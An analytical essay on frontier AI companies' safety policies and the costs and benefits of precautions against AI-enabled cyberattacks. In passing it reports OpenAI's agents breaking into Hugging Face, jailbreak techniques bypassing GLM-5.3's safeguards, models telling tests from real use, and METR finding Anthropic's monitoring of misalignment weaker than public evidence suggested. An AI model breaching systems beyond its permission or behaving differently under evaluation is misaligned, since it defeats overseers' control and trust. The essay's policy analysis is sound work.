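A company can set a wide margin and still abandon it when competitors don't do the same. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make such risks acceptable from its own, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. Williams and Freund point out that the policy's second version widened this exception. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

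In May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people.

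Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. The world could then be less safe than if the careful company had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

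The argument that a careful company should keep developing AI rather than pause depends on how much it reduces the risk from other companies. Suppose there are five companies, and each would add a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe without help from the others. If one pauses, the total falls from about 5% to 4%. Continuing would be safer only if that company's research and example cut the risk from each of the other four by more than a quarter. If its own models added only 0.2%, a cut of more than 5% would be enough. The argument is therefore strong for a company whose models are much safer than its rivals'. It is weak for one whose models are just as dangerous, which is also the case where a promise to pause matters most.

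Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but raise several objections:

- Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable.
- An actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and might have prompted governments and other companies to act together.
- Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.
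- If only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has.

They still came to view the change more favourably. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards. In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a report on its overall risk every three to six months and must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

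OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks without waiting for competitors to do so, and its models were still among the strongest available in December. It could clearly pause for that long and remain competitive, although that does not show that a company could do so for a year. Anthropic did not join the pause. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that would call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

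If another company has an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may also count that as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Each company can make this argument about the others, so it could justify a series of releases that together add a great deal of risk.

### Cyber risk in Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by misaligned AI, and one for AI that automates research. None covers cyberattacks, which had never been a formal category. Earlier versions did list them as an ability under assessment, and the 2023 version required experts to test before release whether an ASL-3 model could enable catastrophic cyberattacks. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have dropped the subject because it no longer expects cyberattacks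 to be catastrophic.

The definition of catastrophe has also changed. In 2023, it covered harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would include a computer worm that did $300 billion in damage. The current definition refers to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it is unclear whether the same worm would qualify.

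The omission does not mean that Anthropic ignores the risk, since it deals with the legal definitions in separate compliance documents and the EU's Code requires companies to assess cyber offence. But Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos when no threshold in the policy required it to, and it could have released the model to everyone without breaking a commitment in that policy. OpenAI had written down what it would do at the Critical level long before Astra, so anyone could check whether it followed through.

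### How outside reviewers rate the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said at what level of model ability they would pause development.

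Those scores predate the 2026 revisions, not all of which weakened the frameworks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds v3.1 better overall than the previous version, but it calls the governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability. Scores for written policies also don't measure what companies do in practice, such as restricting Mythos when no rule required it.

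In October 2026, METR published a review of how Anthropic had applied its policy, covering the part of its risk report on misaligned models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. This is an inability argument, and it will weaken as the models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

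## What margins cost and whether they are worth it

OpenAI's caution over Astra delayed training, led to a large monitoring bill, and made defenders wait for the model. We rarely know how much harm a precaution like this prevents, but we can work out how much it would have to prevent to justify the delays and expense.

### The break-even rule

On average, a precaution pays for itself when

fall in probability × loss > cost

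Suppose delaying a model would cost $500 million and would guard against a $100 billion attack. Dividing the cost by the loss gives 0.005, so the delay must cut the probability of the attack by at least half a percentage point, for example from 2% to 1.5%. The answer moves in proportion to the cost and in inverse proportion to the loss:

| Cost of the precaution | Loss it guards against | Fall in probability needed |
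|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $100 billion | 0.5 percentage points |
| $500 million | $10 billion (NotPetya) | 5 percentage points |
| $500 million | $1 trillion | 0.05 percentage points |
| $50 million | $100 billion | 0.05 percentage points |
| $5 billion | $100 billion | 5 percentage points |

A precaution can't remove more risk than there already is. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion event from all causes is 0.5%, as Henderson and colleagues estimated, a one-year delay costing $500 million would have to prevent every such event, including accidents, to break even. The superforecasters in GovAI's survey gave estimates more favorable to a delay. They thought that freely available AI that could write elite exploits would raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm from about 5% to 15%. Keeping such a model from the public for six months would then remove up to 5 percentage points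 of risk, worth up to $500 million. On the experts' estimates of 12% and 41%, it would be worth up to $1.45 billion.

The company bears much of the cost of a delay but little of the loss from an attack. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost it $1 billion out of the $100 billion, a $500 million delay makes financial sense for the company only if it cuts the probability of an attack by at least 50 percentage points. A company that considered only its own finances would therefore reject most precautions that are worthwhile for society, which is one argument for requiring such precautions by law.

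Smaller incidents do little to justify an expensive delay, but they can justify cheaper measures. *Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee, 2026) collects the known costs of investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two research organisations spent roughly $400,000 on AI use in six days, and OpenAI's own clean-up took three million hours of chip time, which Fortune's sources priced at $4 million to $15 million. Avoiding that clean-up would recover at most 3% of the cost of a $500 million delay. A $1 million improvement in containment would pay for itself if it made such an incident 25 percentage points less likely, using the $4 million estimate, or 7 points less likely, using the $15 million estimate.

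### An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten

Suppose the company's best estimate is that the delay would cut the probability of a $100 billion attack by 0.5 percentage points, but the true figure could be a tenth of that or ten times as much. If all three values are equally likely, the average reduction is (0.05 + 0.5 + 5) ÷ 3, or 1.85 percentage points. The delay is then worth $1.85 billion on average, nearly four times its $500 million cost, although it would only break even if the best estimate were exactly right.

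Nearly all of that value comes from the highest figure. If evidence ruled it out, the average of the other two would be 0.275 points, worth $275 million, and the company should not delay. Uncertainty therefore favours precaution only if the high estimate is credible, since otherwise anyone could justify any precaution by widening the range.

Research that settled the question before the company had to decide would also be valuable. Without it, delaying gains $1.35 billion on average after costs. With it, the company would delay only if the true figure was 5 points, gaining $4.5 billion in one case out of three, or $1.5 billion on average. The company should therefore pay up to $150 million for the research, but less if it would take so long that an attack could happen first.

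### What attackers already have

Withholding a model removes only its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) proposed judging open models, whose files anyone can download, by this standard. Under its framework, analysts first establish how large a threat already is and how well existing defences handle it, then look for evidence that open models make it worse and assess how easily people could defend against the added risk. The paper found that few studies of misuse had done all of this, and that there was little evidence at the time that open models had made cyberattacks worse.

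Open models have since become much more capable. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could also build complete attacks on its own. In simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models as close in ability. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but a US government testing centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber operations.

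Kapoor's test now counts strongly against withholding a model that is no better than GLM-5.3, because attackers can download an equivalent. Withholding Mythos could do more good in April, when no such model was available. By the superforecasters' figures, five months without freely available AI of this kind would reduce the risk by up to 4.2 percentage points. For a worm that would cause $10 billion in damage, that reduction is worth up to about $420 million. This assumes that the delay prevents attacks rather than postponing them. Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to be highest in the first three months after a more capable model appears, so if defenders fix nothing during the delay, it only postpones that period.

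Some observers doubt that restricting Mythos prevented much. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been an open model in April, since GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month without much visible effect. A wave of critical software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit.

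A few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence for Lambert's view. Even if the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm were 41%, the chance of getting through any three months without one would be 88%.

Estimates of marginal risk can also mislead companies that assess each release separately. If five models each add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a $100 billion attack, each adds $300 million in expected loss, which is too little to justify a $500 million precaution. Together they add 1.5 points, or $1.5 billion in expected loss, so a single $500 million precaution that covered all five could be worthwhile.

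### What defenders lose

Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it to fix software. If a delay makes a successful attack 0.8 percentage points less likely, but the flaws left unfixed make one 0.4 points more likely, the net reduction is 0.4 points. For an attack that would cause $100 billion in losses, that reduces the expected loss by $400 million, so a delay costing $500 million would no longer break even.

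Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, helps to show how much defenders lose. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws its models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

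Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The count of 217 fixes given earlier comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the German technology site KIberblick, explains that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, and that the 629 includes them.

Even on the higher count, fixing is much slower than finding. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May and knew of 97 fixes. Since then, it has reported about 650 flaws a month while maintainers have fixed about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws that remain.

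This weakens the claim that restricting Mythos deprived defenders of many fixes. They already had more flaws than they could deal with, and Anthropic says human review limits how many it can report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service that scans projects for free and sends some of them findings that nobody has checked, which can leave the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck found that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity. KIberblick runs a much smaller service that checks every finding before reporting it, and says projects have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported.

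Wider access might still have helped if more people had used the model to write fixes as well as find flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), researchers at the security company 1Password asked two models to fix six serious flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the software behaved. Six flaws are a small sample, and newer models have since appeared, but the study suggests wider access alone would not have cleared the backlog.

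Anthropic's public record also leaves out part of the benefit, because companies in Project Glasswing can fix flaws in their own products without reporting them publicly. Fasano and colleagues say participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, though not all of these have necessarily been fixed. A company can reduce the loss to defenders by giving more of them access while still excluding the general public. Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic combined its programmes for defenders into three levels of access.

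Slow fixing is more dangerous when other people can find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicate findings in Anthropic's ledger in early September and 1,670 in early November. Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, so the jump may have been less sudden than those counts suggest. Anthropic used to give maintainers 90 days before it published details of a flaw. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, says the 30-day limit applies from 2027 and gives the growing chance of rediscovery as the reason. The shorter deadline leaves less time for an attacker to find an unfixed flaw in secret, but it may expose users of any project that can't produce a fix in a month.

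### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should prioritise resilience over restricting who has powerful AI. Resilience means limiting the damage from an attack and recovering quickly, for example by keeping backups that malware can't reach. They think restrictions are hard to enforce, because many organisations will eventually be able to build capable models, and fragile, because the release of a single model can defeat them. Concentrating AI in a few companies may also create single points of failure. Phishing illustrates their view, because a model can't easily tell whether a persuasive email is part of a fraud, but the recipient's email system can check the sender and the links.

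Resilience also protects against accidents and attackers who don't use AI, and it may last longer. Suppose a $100 billion attack has a 1% chance of happening each year. A restriction on an AI model that halves this probability would reduce expected losses by $500 million a year, and so would resilience that halves the damage. If a comparable open model makes the restriction useless after five months, the restriction would save only about $210 million, while five years of resilience would save $2.5 billion.

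However, resilience takes time to build. If better backups and faster patching will take two years, a restriction may be the only protection until then. Maintainers' slow progress with Anthropic's reports suggests that repairs can take at least that long. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that most long-term effort should go into resilience, but their argument doesn't rule out a short restriction that gives defenders time to prepare.

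Restrictions and resilience together save less than the sum of what each would save alone. In the example, halving either the probability or the damage reduces the expected yearly loss from $1 billion to $500 million, and halving both reduces it to $250 million. The second measure therefore saves only $250 million a year, so a government that already has good resilience should be less willing to pay for restrictions.

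### Present harms and speculative ones

Money and attention spent on rare catastrophes may leave less for harms that are already happening. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) made this objection to the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice. The company, which hosts open models, argued that the draft's list of systemic risks prioritised remote hazards over more likely ones, such as widespread outages caused by faulty AI-written code. It also argued that the list suited large developers, which had already written policies on these subjects and could afford the work. Smaller developers depend more on shared research, and there was little agreed evidence for them to draw on.

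Hugging Face accepted that cyber offence was better grounded than most risks on the list, but questioned how much tests of a model could reveal about harm in actual use. Its own examples of more realistic risks included hackers using AI to search huge amounts of data for flaws and leaked passwords. AI-assisted attacks have since become common, so cyber offence is a poor example of a speculative harm crowding out a present one. Many defences, such as patching software quickly, work against both ordinary attacks and a catastrophic worm.

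Funders may have to choose between preventing ordinary attacks and reducing the chance of a severe one. Suppose $1 million of help for small firms would prevent 20 ordinary attacks costing $100,000 each, saving $2 million. If spending the same amount on testing models would cut the chance of a $100 billion attack by one in 100,000, it would reduce expected losses by $1 million, and the small firms should get the money. Testing would be the better use if it cut the chance by one in 10,000, because the expected saving would then be $10 million.

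This comparison matters most for a regulator with a fixed budget or a small developer with few staff. An AI company that stopped testing for catastrophic attacks might not spend the savings on backups.

### Who gains from talk of danger

AI companies can benefit from warnings about their own products, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of others in an open letter about a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences. Several of those companies sell security tools. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity wondered whether Project Glasswing was more a marketing campaign than a response to danger. But VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and KIberblick points out that Garrity's article ends by promoting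 VulnCheck's products.

A warning that benefits the company issuing it is weak evidence of danger, but it can still be true. Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is very dangerous. If the company would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not, the warning should raise our estimate only to 14%. An expensive delay should persuade us more, because a company is less likely to accept one without a good reason. If it would delay 60% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not, a delay should raise our estimate from 10% to 40%.

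Tests by people who don't benefit from the result are better still. Epoch AI's review of Mythos, for example, supports part of Anthropic's warning, so readers can accept that part without trusting the company's motives.

### The case that margins are far too thin

Companies may also gain by playing down danger. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and lead politicians to ask whether AI companies should be allowed to continue. The essay examines five frameworks, most from early 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from advanced AI, published the essay as the authors' own opinion.

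Collman and colleagues found that none of the five companies said how much risk would be acceptable after safeguards, or required anyone to estimate probabilities. The companies listed the dangers they had thought of and made no allowance for ones they had missed. Such gaps matter more when something is searching for them, because an attacker who can find the one unprotected route in a hundred may succeed nearly every time. Collman and colleagues also note that Anthropic removed a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A pause will be more expensive for a company that hasn't prepared for it, so it must prevent more harm to be worthwhile.

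Their case for much larger margins rests mainly on a different harm. They think that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, the most likely outcome is disaster. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of everyone alive would be a loss of about $80 quadrillion, and a $500 million precaution would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of that loss by one in 160 million. For anyone who shares their estimate of the danger, almost any precaution that works is worth its cost. This reasoning doesn't apply to a cyber catastrophe that costs $100 billion, because the same precaution would have to cut the chance by one in 200 to be worth its cost.

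Collman and colleagues' criticism of the missing numbers applies to cyberattacks too. They say a company that considers its estimates too uncertain to be useful should include that uncertainty in the estimates, even if the result is partly a guess. This seems right for the break-even calculation, because nobody can check whether a $500 million precaution was worthwhile if the company says only that the risk is low. Publishing a range of 0.05 to 5 percentage points would at least let critics argue about the top of the range.

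### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem of deciding when to act the "evidence dilemma". AI models improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that prove ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger.

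How bad it is to act early depends on how easily people can reverse the decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, in which case it brings a 3% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. A precaution costs $500 million a year and removes the whole risk, and after one year everyone will know whether the danger was real. Over ten years, the average gains compared with never acting are:

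| Policy | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to stop for ten years | $1 billion |
| Wait a year, then act only if the danger is real | $4.5 billion |
| Act now, and stop after a year if the danger is not real | $4.6 billion |

Waiting is far better than adopting a precaution that nobody can cancel, but slightly worse than adopting one that ends if later evidence weighs against it. A law or company policy with a fixed review date therefore needs less evidence to justify it than a permanent one. Similarly, an open release needs stronger evidence of safety than a restricted one because nobody can recall it.

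The example assumes that a year is enough to learn the truth. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. If waiting will only produce more tests with the same weakness, there is less reason to wait. Safeguards also take time to prepare. If they take four months and the evidence arrives two months before attackers can use the model, a company that waits for the evidence will have its safeguards ready two months late.

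### Judging a precaution when nothing happens

If a company takes a precaution and no catastrophe follows, the precaution may have worked, or there may have been no danger. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that the danger is real, and think the precaution would stop a real catastrophe 90% of the time. If nothing happens, the chance that the danger was real falls only to 47%. To learn more, we need to know what happened where people took no precautions.

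The PHP emergency shows how hard it can be to get that evidence. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, and the flaws known as PHP2Shell were part of October's wave of critical disclosures. Lambert thinks the industry then assigned more people to fixing software, and he cites a report that emergency response teams were strained. At the end of the month, he wrote that the disruption had so far affected only organisations that run large digital products.

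The limited disruption could mean that the emergency work succeeded, or that attackers would have done little harm anyway. Investigators could compare sites that installed the fixes at once with similar sites that waited. If the slower sites also escaped harm, attackers may have had less interest in the flaws than people feared.

We can judge whether the response was reasonable without knowing exactly what it prevented. If it cost $1 billion in staff time and lost business, and a mass attack would have cost $50 billion, it had to reduce the chance of that attack by at least 2 percentage points to be worth it. A reduction of that size seems plausible because the flaws were critical and so many websites use the software.

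The exploitation rate for flaws that Anthropic's models discovered is just as hard to interpret. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 such flaws, or 0.45%. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but we would also expect a low rate if defenders had fixed the important flaws first. Comparing the rate for flaws that maintainers fixed quickly with the rate for equally serious flaws that they fixed slowly would help to separate the two explanations.

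The Year 2000 computer repairs were an expensive precaution. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. The research firm Gartner estimated that fixing them would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. When 2000 arrived, there were few serious failures, and many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax.

The Y2K bug was a real fault. Programmers found and repaired it in many systems, but some of the errors they missed caused harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 wrongly received low-risk results from a test for Down's syndrome. But the economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was unnecessary. Countries and small firms that had prepared far less also had few serious problems, which suggests that organizations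 could often have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

The comparison is imperfect, because countries that spent little often depended less on computers and could use software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. It is still better evidence than the quiet New Year alone. The repairs could have been worthwhile overall even if some of the spending was wasted. Banks and power companies had good reason to repair their systems early, since a failure could have spread to millions of customers, while a small office whose computer might print the wrong date on a letter could safely have waited.
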